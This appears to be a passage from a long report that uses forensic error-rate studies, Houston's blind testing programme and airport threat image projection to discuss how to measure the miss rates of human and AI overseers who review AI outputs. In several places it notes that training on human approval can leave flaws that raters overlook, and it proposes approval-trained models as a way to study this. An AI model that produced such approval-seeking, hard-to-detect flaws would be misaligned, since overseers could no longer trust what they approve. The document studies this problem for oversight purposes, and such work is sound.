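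Luck accounts for some of this unevenness. Even if every examiner had the same small chance of error, most would finish a short test with no mistakes and a few would make one or two. Ulery and colleagues warn that the spread they observed between examiners overstates the true spread for this reason. But Monson and colleagues tested whether chance alone could explain their data, and the results strongly suggested that examiners' error rates really differ.

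An average rate for the profession is therefore a poor guide to any particular examiner. A court told that the rate is "under 1 per cent" may be hearing from an examiner who almost never errs or from one who errs one time in five. Similarly, if an organisation's AI reviewers miss 1 per cent of flaws on average, all of them may miss 1 per cent, or one in twenty may miss 20 per cent while the rest miss none. Better training for everyone might help in the first case, but in the second most reviewers have nothing to gain from it, and the organisation needs to find the weak ones. Uneven error rates also complicate trials of training, because a course that taught nothing can look effective if the weakest reviewer happens to be in the untrained group.

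### What a second examiner catches

In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same wrong identification. For the six pairs of prints that were wrongly identified, 143 other examiners judged the latent print usable and compared the prints, and none declared a match. Ulery and colleagues conclude that an independent second examination should be highly effective against this kind of error. In the 2025 study, too, no second examiner reproduced a wrong identification. The corresponding figure for shoe prints was 1.1 per cent in *Accuracy, reproducibility, and repeatability of forensic footwear examiner decisions* (2022).

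Wrong exclusions are harder to catch in this way. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 per cent of the matching pairs they saw, so if they erred independently, two of them would both exclude the same matching pair about 0.3 per cent of the time (5.3 per cent squared). The rate estimated from the 2011 data is 0.85 per cent, almost three times as high, because some pairs mislead many people. Fifteen of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one matching pair with a badly distorted print, and nobody identified it. From the retest group's results, Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner would confirm 19 per cent of wrong exclusions and disagree with the rest. The equivalent share confirmed was 15 per cent in the 2025 fingerprint study and 20 per cent for shoe prints.

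A second examiner caught more errors than the 70 per cent that the original examiner would have caught on a second look. Part of this advantage arises because examiners with high error rates make a disproportionate share of the errors, so a colleague picked at random is likely to be more accurate than the person who made the mistake, regardless of any benefit from a fresh perspective.

These figures apply only when the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided. In most casework the second examiner does know, and many agencies don't verify exclusions at all. A code reviewer who sees a colleague's approval before she reads the code also knows the earlier decision, so the forensic figures are too optimistic for her.

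The forensic results may also be too optimistic for AI outputs. Often only one examiner makes a particular wrong fingerprint identification. But if training on human approval leaves mainly the flaws that most raters overlook, two reviewers will often miss the same flaw, much as 15 of 18 examiners misread the same distorted print. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, but an organisation can measure it by having two people separately judge the same flawed outputs and counting how often both accept one.

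Using another AI model as the second examiner raises the same concern. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) reports that a second model re-judged 40 items and agreed with every original verdict. The paper treats this as agreement between models, not verification, because two models can make the same error.

### How to score an inconclusive

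Examiners in the 2011 study varied more in how often they reached firm conclusions than in how often they were wrong. On non-matching pairs, individual examiners reached firm conclusions in 7 to 96 per cent of comparisons. One examiner made no wrong exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5 per cent of non-matching pairs and identified only 16 per cent of matching ones. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute such differences to each examiner's unstated decision thresholds.

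*How to make better forensic decisions* points out that the hard items fall between an examiner's criteria for a match and for an exclusion. An examiner can therefore lower her error rate without becoming more skilled by moving the two criteria further apart, so that she decides only the easy cases.

How much this matters depends on how the researchers score the undecided answers. In the 2025 fingerprint study, examiners responded to non-matching pairs with 0.2 per cent wrong identifications, 69.8 per cent exclusions, 12.9 per cent inconclusives and 17.2 per cent "no value". On matching pairs they gave 62.6 per cent identifications, 4.2 per cent wrong exclusions, 17.5 per cent inconclusives and 15.8 per cent "no value". Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, set out four scoring rules. Applied to these figures, with the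 "no value" responses left out, the rules give the following error rates:

| Treatment of inconclusives | Non-matching pairs | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 0.2% | 5% |
| Left out, so that only firm decisions count | 0.3% | 6% |
| Counted as half an error | 8% | 15% |
| Counted as errors | 16% | 26% |

The first two rules give nearly the same rate here, but counting inconclusives as errors multiplies the rate for non-matching pairs by more than 50. Luby and Kadane find that it raises the 2011 study's rate from 0.1 to 21 per cent. Researchers usually report the lowest of the four rates, which counts inconclusives as correct.

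Leaving inconclusives out of the error rate can also produce absurd results. The FBI doesn't let its firearms examiners exclude a bullet from fine marks alone unless they have a gun of the same make and model, and some other laboratories may have the same rule. About 7 per cent of the examiners in the firearms study worked under such a rule. An examiner who never excludes can give only one firm answer, a match, so every firm answer she gives on a non-matching pair is wrong. Luby and Kadane calculate an error rate of 100 per cent for the examiners who made no such exclusions, but 0.4 per cent if inconclusives are counted as correct.

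An inconclusive answer can be a fault of the examiner or a fair description of the item. *Blind testing in firearms*, which describes a laboratory's quality-control programme, compares inconclusives to the detection limit of a chemical test, but adds that they may also be a form of error. Luby and Kadane suggest using the pattern of answers to tell whether the examiner or the item is responsible. Suppose eight examiners each judge four pairs, and a quarter of their answers are inconclusive. The examiners are the cause if two of them answered "inconclusive" every time and the others never did. If instead all eight were undecided about the same pair and no other, the cause is that pair. In real data, Luby and Kadane compare how much the share of inconclusives varies between examiners with how much it varies between items, and attribute a corresponding part of the inconclusives to examiners.

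In the 2011 fingerprint study, this method attributes to examiners only 7 per cent of the inconclusives on matching pairs and 16 per cent of those on non-matching pairs. For bullets, among firearms examiners who did make exclusions based on fine marks, the shares are 53 per cent on matching pairs and 74 per cent on non-matching pairs. If only those shares of the inconclusives count as errors, the error rate on non-matching pairs is roughly 3 per cent for fingerprints and 43 per cent for bullets, although both studies reported rates below 1 per cent. However, the method treats disagreement as error, and when only one examiner calls a pair inconclusive, that examiner may be the only careful one.

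Inconclusive answers can also be informative. Guyll and colleagues, in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, tested 228 firearms examiners and found that inconclusives were more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns. They argue that an inconclusive is therefore some evidence of innocence. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Misuse of statistical method results in highly biased interpretation of forensic evidence*, dispute the statistics behind the study's interpretation. The 2011 fingerprint study found the opposite pattern. Undecided answers were about twice as likely on matching pairs as on non-matching ones, partly because the matching pairs contained more poor prints.

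How to score an overseer's undecided answer should depend on what happens to the output next. Suppose reviewers respond to flawed and sound outputs at the rates that examiners showed in 2025, counting "no value" as undecided. If the organisation releases every output that nobody flags, 30 per cent of the flawed outputs get through. If it releases only outputs that a reviewer explicitly approves, 0.2 per cent of the flawed outputs get through, but 37 per cent of the sound ones are also held back. The examiners' low rate of wrong identifications depends on their freedom to withhold a match, and few organisations would let reviewers hold back more than a third of good work.

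### The dispute over handwriting

Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, tested 86 document examiners, who made 3,713 decisions about pairs of samples written by different people. In 114 of these decisions (3.1 per cent), the examiner wrongly declared that one person had definitely written both samples.

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, makes three changes to that figure. He first removes inconclusives from the denominator because they are not judgements about who wrote a sample, which leaves 3,166 decisions and an error rate of 3.6 per cent. He then counts as errors 147 cases in which examiners wrongly said that the same person had "probably" written both samples, which raises the rate to 8.2 per cent. He thinks jurors treat "probably" much like "definitely", so a wrong answer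 of either kind does the same harm. Finally, he counts only examiners who completed every comparison, because the others had declined some of their work, and the rate rises to 9.1 per cent.

In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin and colleagues deny that they treated inconclusives as correct. They counted inconclusives neither as errors in their false-positive rate nor as successes in their rate of correct exclusions. They had already published the rate that Kukucka prefers, as one of several. They object to merging "probably" with "definitely" because examiners use them to convey different strengths of evidence, and they say that the jury studies he cites don't support his claim. They also report that his second calculation should give 9.3 per cent, which is higher than his own figure. Participants who left comparisons unfinished could not choose which ones to do, and the researchers had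 arranged the order so that even half a set would be representative.

The disagreement between 3.1 and 3.6 per cent matters least in this exchange. Either figure is defensible if the researchers also report how many answers were inconclusive. The "probably" answers affect the rate much more, and whether to include them depends on how people act on them. If an overseer writes "looks fine, though I'm not certain" about a flawed output, she has in effect accepted it if her manager releases it on that basis, but not if the manager orders another check.

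Kukucka also found that errors in the handwriting study were widespread. With "probably" answers included, 89 per cent of the examiners who had judged at least 40 non-matching sets made at least one error of this kind. Errors are therefore not always concentrated in a few people, as they were in fingerprints and firearms, and a tester has to check for this in each new group of overseers.

### Volunteers, missing answers and declared tests

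Ulery and colleagues could not draw a random sample of American fingerprint examiners because nobody has a complete list of them. Most of their participants were volunteers, and some had employers who encouraged or required them to take part. In the firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 actively participated. People who expect to do well may be more likely to volunteer and to stay in the study. In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), Khan and Carriquiry argue that such samples cannot support claims about a whole discipline, even though judges are told that they can.

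Missing answers can distort a measured error rate more than a skewed sample does. Suppose an examiner receives 100 non-matching pairs, answers 60 of them with one error, and skips the 40 hardest. Her measured error rate is 1.7 per cent. If she would have got 10 of those 40 wrong, her rate on the full set is 11 per cent, but no one could tell that from her 60 answers. If she had skipped pairs at random, the measured rate would still be a fair estimate. Statisticians call missing answers "non-ignorable" when the reason for skipping an item is related to the answer the person would have given.

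Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, use a study of palm prints to estimate how much missing answers could affect error rates. Of the comparisons used to calculate the study's rate of wrong identifications, 44 per cent of the enrolled examiners answered none, and the rest left 37 per cent of theirs unanswered. Khan and Carriquiry treat each missing answer as an unknown and estimate it together with the error rate. They conclude that a reported rate of 0.4 per cent could be at least 8.4 per cent, or over 28 per cent if inconclusive answers also count as missing.

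These estimates show that the published answers are compatible with a very wide range of error rates, but they don't measure how often examiners err. The models use no information about which examiners dropped out or which items they skipped, because researchers seldom publish it, and Khan and Carriquiry say that the models don't solve the problem. The 2025 fingerprint study is less exposed to this problem because its software did not let examiners skip or reorder pairs, but some examiners stopped early, and about 9 per cent of the assigned comparisons have no response.

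Examiners in all the main studies knew they were being tested. Ulery and colleagues acknowledge that some may have tried harder than usual to reach conclusions, or been more or less cautious than in casework. Monson and colleagues considered a test that participants would not recognise, but rejected it because the law required informed consent and because test bullets might get mixed up with real evidence. Thompson observes more generally that researchers know little about how forensic examiners set their thresholds in actual cases.

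The measured error rates may be higher than those in casework, because both fingerprint studies and the firearms study used difficult comparisons, and the examiners worked without the checks that a laboratory would normally add. Monson and colleagues therefore suggest that their rates may be an upper bound on errors in casework. But the measured rates may also be too low, because the examiners volunteered, knew they were being tested, and did not return all their answers. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so nobody can say whether the true rate is higher or lower than the published one.

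### Whether flawed studies are worth anything

In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), the statisticians Cuellar, Vanderplas and two colleagues examined the design and analysis of every black-box study of firearms comparison they found in a literature search. They concluded that the flaws are too serious for these studies to establish whether firearms comparison is valid.

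In *Towards cumulative forensic science*, Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) object to reading this critique to mean that a study with certain flaws is useful only for planning better research. They want forensic scientists to combine imperfect studies, as medical researchers do in systematic reviews, so that flawed studies can still add to the evidence. Combining studies helps most when their flaws differ. If every study relies on volunteers who know they are being tested, the combined estimate will have the same bias as the individual studies, and its margin of error will be misleadingly narrow.

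Even a flawed study can show that examiners make mistakes. Six wrong identifications by experienced examiners are enough to refute the old claim of a zero error rate, and volunteer bias doesn't change that, since volunteers are if anything likely to be better than average. It is much harder to show that the error rate in casework is below 1 per cent, because any flaw in the study that could hide errors weakens the evidence. Likewise, even a rough test can show that AI overseers miss a type of flaw, but showing that they don't miss it requires a very good test.

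### How many trials a test needs

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that an overseer rarely misses flaws. Suppose she misses a proportion p of flawed outputs, and each output is an independent trial. The chance that she misses none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a perfect score on 300 flawed outputs is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit for any error-free test, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent would take a perfect score on about 3,000 flawed outputs. One miss in 300 raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

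Only flawed outputs count towards these totals, because a sound output has no flaw for the overseer to miss. If 5 per cent of ordinary outputs are flawed, a tester needs to sample about 6,000 of them to get 300 flawed ones.

By this rule, most tests are too small to certify anyone. In the 2011 study, each examiner saw an average of 33 non-matching pairs. An examiner who made no wrong identifications on 33 pairs could still have an error rate of almost 9 per cent, so Ulery and colleagues say they could not measure this rate precisely for individuals. *We Fixed the Scorer First* calculates that its 40 agreements allow a disagreement rate of about 7 per cent, but the effects it was trying to confirm were only around half a per cent.

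The rule also assumes independent trials, but trials in black-box studies aren't independent, because each examiner judges many items and many examiners judge the same item. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) warns that simple estimates are unsafe for such data. For example, suppose that one overseer in twenty misses 20 per cent of flaws and the rest miss none, for an average miss rate of 1 per cent. If 300 different overseers each judged one flawed output, the chance of no errors would be only about 5 per cent. If ten overseers each judged 30 flawed outputs, there would also be 300 trials, but there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten was a weak overseer, in which case the group would make no errors.

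Monson and colleagues allowed for differences between examiners when they calculated their margins of error. Their 95 per cent interval for the rate of wrong identifications of bullets runs from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. Treating all 2,842 comparisons as independent would have given about 0.4 to 1.1 per cent, which overstates the precision of the estimate.

With a fixed number of trials, a tester will usually learn more about a workforce by having many overseers judge a few outputs each than by having a few overseers judge many. To certify one overseer, the tester has to give that person hundreds of flawed outputs. In both cases the outputs should differ from one another, because the tester learns very little about how well overseers catch other flaws from 300 verdicts on the same ten.

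## Proficiency tests, blind tests and planted flaws

A proficiency test, given periodically on prepared items, can show that an examiner is able to reach correct answers. Black-box studies estimate how often her profession errs. To learn how often she herself errs at work, a laboratory needs to include items with known answers among her ordinary cases.

Courts and managers can easily mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another. Koehler (2008) argues in *Fingerprint Error Rates and Proficiency Tests* that an examiner's training and experience are not enough to judge her risk of error, and that an industry-wide error rate is relevant to a particular case. That rate is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known about the examiner, though the firearms studies show how far an individual can be from the average.

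Accredited laboratories must take proficiency tests, and most of these are declared, meaning staff know which items are the test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the tests as a minimal check on a laboratory as a whole and notes that the company selling them does not claim they can estimate error rates. An entrance exam for AI overseers would have the same limits. A perfect score on 20 flawed summaries would show that a reviewer understands the task, but she could still be missing about one flaw in seven.

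### Why declared tests mislead

Proficiency test items are often too easy. In *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019) surveyed people who had taken a declared fingerprint test. They found that its prints were of high quality and that respondents thought it relatively easy. The test did separate experienced from inexperienced respondents, so it had some value as a check on competence.

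People also work differently when they know that someone will mark the result. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control sent clinical laboratories some declared test samples and others disguised as patient samples. Most of the laboratories scored perfectly on the declared samples, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma*, laboratories had given the declared samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory for a second opinion. A score obtained this way doesn't measure any one analyst's performance, and it is little evidence of how the laboratory treats an ordinary sample.

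Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national proficiency study with a similar result, in which false positives and false negatives were both more frequent on blind samples than on declared ones.

Declared tests can also leave many answers unscored. On one firearms test, almost half the responses were inconclusive. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* criticizes the examiners' professional association for calling some inconclusive responses inappropriate without explaining how to identify them.

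### Two pairs of prints that misled many examiners

Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, used a mandatory test to study how examiners perform on hard items. High-level examiners from 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies had five days to complete it online. Two of the fingerprint pairs were close non-matches, which are prints from different people that look alike. In each, the examiner would find eight points that agreed and then one that did not.

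Examiners wrongly declared a match in 17 of 107 responses to one pair (15.9 per cent) and 27 of 96 responses to the other (28.1 per cent). Even if every agency missing from those counts had answered correctly, the rates would still be 14 and 22 per cent. The 2011 American study found a rate of 0.1 per cent. Part of the gap may be because the instructions discouraged inconclusive answers, as Chinese casework does, and so made examiners decide when they would otherwise have declined to.

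The written comments suggest how the errors arose. Examiners who declared a match had often noted no important difference between the prints. A smaller share had seen a difference but dismissed it as an unimportant artefact. Practice in looking for differences might help the first group, while the second would need to learn when a difference matters.

Other researchers had already used one of the two pairs. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) reports that 11 of 124 examiners wrongly matched it in one earlier study and 3 of 29 in another. Three groups of examiners therefore had error rates of 9, 10 and 16 per cent on the same pair. The rate varied less than twofold between groups, but it was about a hundred times higher on this pair than on the average non-matching pair of 2011.

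The share of hard items can therefore matter more than the skill of the average examiner. Suppose examiners wrongly match 0.1 per cent of ordinary non-matching pairs and 20 per cent of very close ones. If one pair in a hundred is very close, their overall error rate is 0.3 per cent. If one in ten is very close, it is 2.1 per cent, and even examiners who erred half as often would have a rate of about 1 per cent. Similarly, people reviewing AI outputs could miss several times as many flaws after a new model arrives if more of its flaws were subtle, even if the reviewers were as skilled as before.

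Koehler and Liu's pairs were extreme, so the error rates of 15.9 and 28.1 per cent are not estimates of how often people err in casework. Estimating that would also require knowing how often such pairs turn up.

### A library of close non-matches

Examiners rarely see close non-matches in training because finding the pairs takes so much work. They had shared some examples from casework, but nobody knew the ground truth for those. Eldridge and colleagues therefore built a library from prints of known origin. About 100 donors gave full sets of prints, and ten experts chose five areas of each donor's skin that they expected to resemble other people's. The donors then left ten marks from each chosen area, plus five incidental marks from handling objects. Police laboratories in several countries searched their databases for the closest prints from other people.

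The library holds about 5,500 marks. Each comes with at least three prints from the true donor, of low, medium and high quality, and with prints from two or four other people. Trainers can use these to build exercises of a chosen difficulty. Only vetted police agencies in countries that have contributed prints can use the library.

To see whether the experts had chosen well, Eldridge and colleagues took nine hard non-matching pairs from the chosen areas and nine from the incidental marks, which no expert had picked. Between 40 and 47 examiners judged each item. They made very few false matches, but more on the incidental marks than on the chosen areas, and they disagreed about which pairs were close non-matches. The result gives testers reason to doubt that specialists can predict which items will mislead their colleagues. It doesn't prove the experts' criteria useless, because the participants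 knew what the study was about and were probably on their guard. The experiment did not test whether practising with the library reduces errors.

### Blind testing in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves mainly the city's police, began adding mock cases to its analysts' ordinary work in 2015. According to the center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026), the programme was still running in the autumn of 2025. Analysts know that it exists but not which cases are tests. A separate quality division prepares the mock cases and aims for them to make up about 5 per cent of each section's workload.

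Blind tests have to disguise the paperwork as well as the evidence. Hundl and colleagues describe how staff invent a suspect, obtain a genuine police case number, submit the request in the name of a cooperating officer and send the item through the police property room. Staff fill in forms with their non-dominant hand because analysts noticed that the testers' writing was neater than a police officer's. For fingerprint cases, volunteers handle everyday objects after their prints have been added to the regional database under false names. For firearms cases, staff fire guns that the police were going to destroy, and once fired into a cow's liver because bullets recovered from a water tank look too pristine. They mark some bullets with ultraviolet ink, invisible to the examiner, to track which gun fired each one.

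By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 mock cases and recognised 51 of them as mock, about 6 per cent. The drugs section recognised 31 of those 51. One firearms examiner thought the evidence looked "too clean", and a fingerprint analyst noticed prints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. In a smaller Dutch trial, which mixed 21 mock cases with 779 real ones, firearms examiners recognised 3 of the mock cases because the requests combined cartridge cases in an unusual way.

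Houston's director gives analysts a $10 gift card for correctly reporting a test, but an analyst who reports a real case as a test owes him a dollar. With one test in every twenty cases, an analyst who guessed at random would lose money. Analysts have to explain what gave the test away, and the quality division uses the explanation to disguise the next test better.

Examiners may answer differently when they recognise a test. In *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues compared Houston firearms tests that examiners had recognised as tests with those they had not. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners who recognised a test were 43.5 per cent more likely to answer "inconclusive", which avoids the risk of a wrong answer. But only 3 of the 11 examiners recognised any, and the items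 they recognised may have been unusual in other respects. Critics have raised further objections, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper. An overseer who suspects a test can similarly play safe by flagging whatever seems doubtful.

### What errors appeared

The quality division judged all 901 results satisfactory, but a satisfactory result is not necessarily a correct one. In the firearms section, the division accepts an inconclusive result if the evidence could justify it. *Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 cases up to 2021. Examiners made no wrong identifications or exclusions, but they were undecided on 31 per cent of the matching comparisons and 74 per cent of the non-matching ones. They gave only 37 firm answers on non-matching items, and even if the comparisons were independent, no errors in 37 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 8 per cent. Two examiners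 had to agree on every conclusion, so the results describe the laboratory's procedure and not any individual. The testers deliberately chose hard items, so inconclusive results may be less common in real cases.

In the fingerprint section, blind tests exposed a weakness that a declared test would probably have missed. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* describes 376 prints in 144 mock cases. Examiners made no false identifications, but they reported no match for 41 per cent of the prints even though the right person was in the database. The search software was mostly responsible, because it put that person among its top ten candidates only 41.7 per cent of the time. When it did return the right candidate, examiners wrongly ruled the person out only twice. A declared test that gives examiners two prints to compare leaves out the search. A test of AI oversight that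 shows reviewers only the outputs an automated filter has flagged would likewise leave out everything the filter did not flag.

The programme also caught mistakes by the testers. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality division had contaminated the sample.

### Obstacles

Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies for most sections cost little, though the blood samples came to almost $29,000 in 2018. Police cooperation is harder to obtain, since the tests depend on officers lending their names and on access to police databases. The laboratory must also keep test samples out of CODIS, the national DNA database. It keeps an internal list of DNA profiles for this purpose, but the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) recorded that the laboratory had accidentally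 uploaded two test profiles.

Staff may oppose blind tests less than laboratory managers expect. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (Gardner and Neuman, 2023) surveyed 338 examiners and found no particularly strong views on blind testing. Examiners whose laboratories already used blind tests viewed them more favourably, either because they had got used to the tests or because laboratories with willing staff are more likely to adopt them.

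### Projected threats in airport baggage

Airport baggage screening has the most developed system of planted items. Software called threat image projection adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag while a screener is inspecting it. The software then shows her a message that the threat was artificial if she flagged the bag, or what she missed if she passed it. The airport measures each screener's hit rate during ordinary shifts without anyone having to smuggle a weapon into the queue. The screener also gets prompt feedback, which real threats rarely provide because a missed one usually goes unnoticed.

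The effect on real threats is much harder to measure. Projected images make targets less rare, and the feedback may keep screeners alert, but real bombs are too rare for an airport to tell whether its screeners now catch more of them. A rising score on projected images could also mean that screeners have memorised the images or learned to spot ones that look pasted in. A hit rate alone doesn't separate sensitivity from response bias, so the airport also has to track how many harmless bags each screener flags.

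### Getting ground truth for AI outputs

An organisation could test its AI overseers in much the same way, and more cheaply, because text and code are as easy to alter as an X-ray image. To plant a flaw, a tester takes an output that experts have checked, inserts one error and gives the original to other overseers as a sound item. For example, she might change a true statement that the liver breaks down paracetamol to say that the kidneys do. Because the two versions differ only in the flaw, overseers can't score well by reacting to the topic or style. The tester also knows where the flaw is, so she can check whether an overseer who flags the answer has found it. Houston's contaminated cocaine shows why she also needs to check that the original is sound.

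Expert verification uses real outputs, so nobody has to invent flaws. Specialists recheck the outputs with more time than the overseer had, using reference works and without seeing her verdict. Any flaw they miss is recorded as sound in the answer key, so the test omits the subtlest flaws, and an overseer who finds one is marked wrong.

They must also recheck outputs that the overseer accepted. Suppose she judges 1,000 outputs, flags 80 and accepts 920. Experts find that 30 of the 80 are flawed. Those are her hits, but any misses are among the 920 she accepted. If the experts recheck a random quarter of those (230) and find 5 flawed, she probably missed about 20 in all. That means she caught about 30 of 50 flawed outputs, a hit rate of 60 per cent. Because this estimate is based on only 5 observed misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

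Outcomes can reveal flaws that every expert overlooked, as when a program crashes or a biopsy contradicts an AI system's reading of a scan. But they arrive late, and usually only for outputs that somebody acted on. They can also mislead, because faulty code may run for years before anything triggers the fault. A sensible tester would use planted flaws to get enough test cases, and use verified outputs and outcomes to check that the planted flaws are realistic.

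### Grading difficulty and hiding the tests

A miss rate means little unless the tester also reports how hard the items were. It is better to grade difficulty by results than by opinion. In Houston's tests, comparisons involving two guns of the same class produced no more inconclusive answers than the rest, although the testers had expected them to be harder. The type of evidence did make a difference, with 62 per cent of answers inconclusive for bullets and 22 per cent for cartridge cases. A tester can give each output to a pilot group of overseers, grade it by the share who get it wrong, and then use it to test other people. Measurable properties of an item can also indicate its difficulty. CSAFE's researchers scored Houston's fingerprints with image-quality software and found that examiners judged 68 per cent of the good prints correctly, but only 31 per cent of the worst. For AI outputs,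 length or the number of files a code change touches might serve the same purpose, but testers would have to check that these predict errors.

Test items should arrive through the same queue as ordinary work, in the same format and with a plausible history. Overseers should know that tests exist, and the tester should record which tests they recognise and analyse those separately. The tests need sound items as well as flawed ones, or overseers will learn that every test calls for a flag. The system also has to withdraw each planted flaw as soon as the overseer gives a verdict, so that it doesn't reach a live product.

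Each reviewer sees few planted flaws, which limits what the tests can show about her. If she judges 200 outputs a week, and 5 per cent of them are tests, half of them flawed, she sees five planted flaws a week. She would need more than a year to see 300, the number needed to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, and by then the model may have changed. A team of 20 such reviewers would give 300 verdicts on planted flaws in three weeks, enough to notice quickly if the team's miss rate jumps after a new release.

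### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Testers can only plant flaws they think of. The flaws that survive training on human approval are ones that raters overlooked, and testers may fail to think of them for the same reason. Overseers could then catch every planted flaw but miss many of the model's own. Disguising planted flaws better wouldn't solve this, because an overseer can mistake a planted flaw for a genuine one and still find it easier to catch than the flaws the model produces.

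The objection undermines good scores more than bad ones. If the model's own flaws are subtler than planted ones, overseers who miss 40 per cent of planted flaws probably miss even more of the model's own. For the same reason, a low miss rate on planted flaws doesn't show that oversight is working.

A tester can partly measure how much easier the planted flaws are to catch by giving the same overseers flaws that the model produced and that experts or outcomes have confirmed. If the overseers catch 80 per cent of the planted flaws and 50 per cent of the model's, the planted set is too easy, and the tester should discard the items that nearly everyone catches. This comparison leaves out any flaw that neither experts nor outcomes have exposed.

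She can also ask a model to write flaws that are as convincing as possible and keep those that deceive a pilot group, much like searching a fingerprint database for lookalikes. This makes the test hard, but it can't estimate the ordinary miss rate because she has selected the flaws for being deceptive. Some will have deceived the pilot group by luck, so she needs to try them on new overseers to find out how hard they are to catch.

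Testers could imitate the problem more closely by training a model on raters' approval, using tasks whose answers can be checked but are hidden from the raters, such as mathematics problems or code with a secret set of tests. The model's remaining errors would come from being trained to win approval, which is the source of error that concerns critics of planted flaws, and the testers would still know the correct answers. The results would apply to tasks that have no answer key, such as essays, medical advice or research plans, only if raters overlook similar things there.

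## Rare flaws

Houston's mock cases and the weapons projected into airport X-rays add targets for staff who seldom see a real one. These extra targets may change how well the staff search, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Two other problems are easy to confuse with the tendency to miss flaws because they are rare. One is the vigilance decrement, a decline in performance over time on watch, which a break can reverse even if targets stay rare. The other is that most flags can be wrong when flaws are rare, even if the overseer is as alert and skilled as ever, because there are far more sound outputs to flag by mistake.

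### The arithmetic

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed, and an overseer flags 80 per cent of the flawed outputs and 20 per cent of the sound ones, which makes her d′ 1.68. She flags 80 flawed outputs and 1,980 sound ones, so only about 4 per cent of her flags are right. The people who follow up her flags will soon ask her to flag fewer outputs. If she cuts her false alarms to 2 per cent of the sound outputs without getting better at telling flawed from sound, she will catch only about 36 per cent of the flawed ones.

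| Her criterion | Flaws flagged (of 100) | Sound outputs flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 | 1,980 | 4% | 80% |
| Stricter | 36 | 198 | 15% | 97% |
| Best for accuracy | 3 | 2 | about 60% | 99% |

With the criterion in the last row, she is right as often as possible but misses 97 of the 100 flaws. Such a strict criterion is a reasonable response to rarity if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, and a very bad one if a missed flaw is a thousand times worse than a wasted check. An organisation that rewards reviewers for accuracy encourages them to be this strict in either case.

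Better sensitivity would ease the trade-off, but the improvement would have to be large. To catch 80 of the 100 flaws with only 80 false alarms, she would need a d′ of about 3.2, nearly twice what she has.

### What happens when targets become rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that these people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the pictures did.

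A particular kind of flaw can be rare even when flaws in general are not. For example, an overseer may see a wrong figure every day but a deleted test once a year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players had little practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

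Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners, who searched long blocks of images with few threats and no feedback. Between these blocks, the screeners searched a short one in which threats were common and they learned after each image whether they had been right. Like untrained observers, the screeners did worse when threats were rare. After the short block, they were more willing to report a threat, and they remained so when threats became rare again. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as one of several in which professionals behaved much like novices.

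The effect also occurs in fingerprint comparison. In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, Growns and Kukucka (2021) had 287 people each judge 100 pairs of prints, of which 10, 50 or 90 per cent matched. Half the participants got feedback after every pair. These participants were more likely to miss a match when matches were rare, and more likely to wrongly match a non-matching pair when non-matches were rare. Participants without feedback showed neither change.

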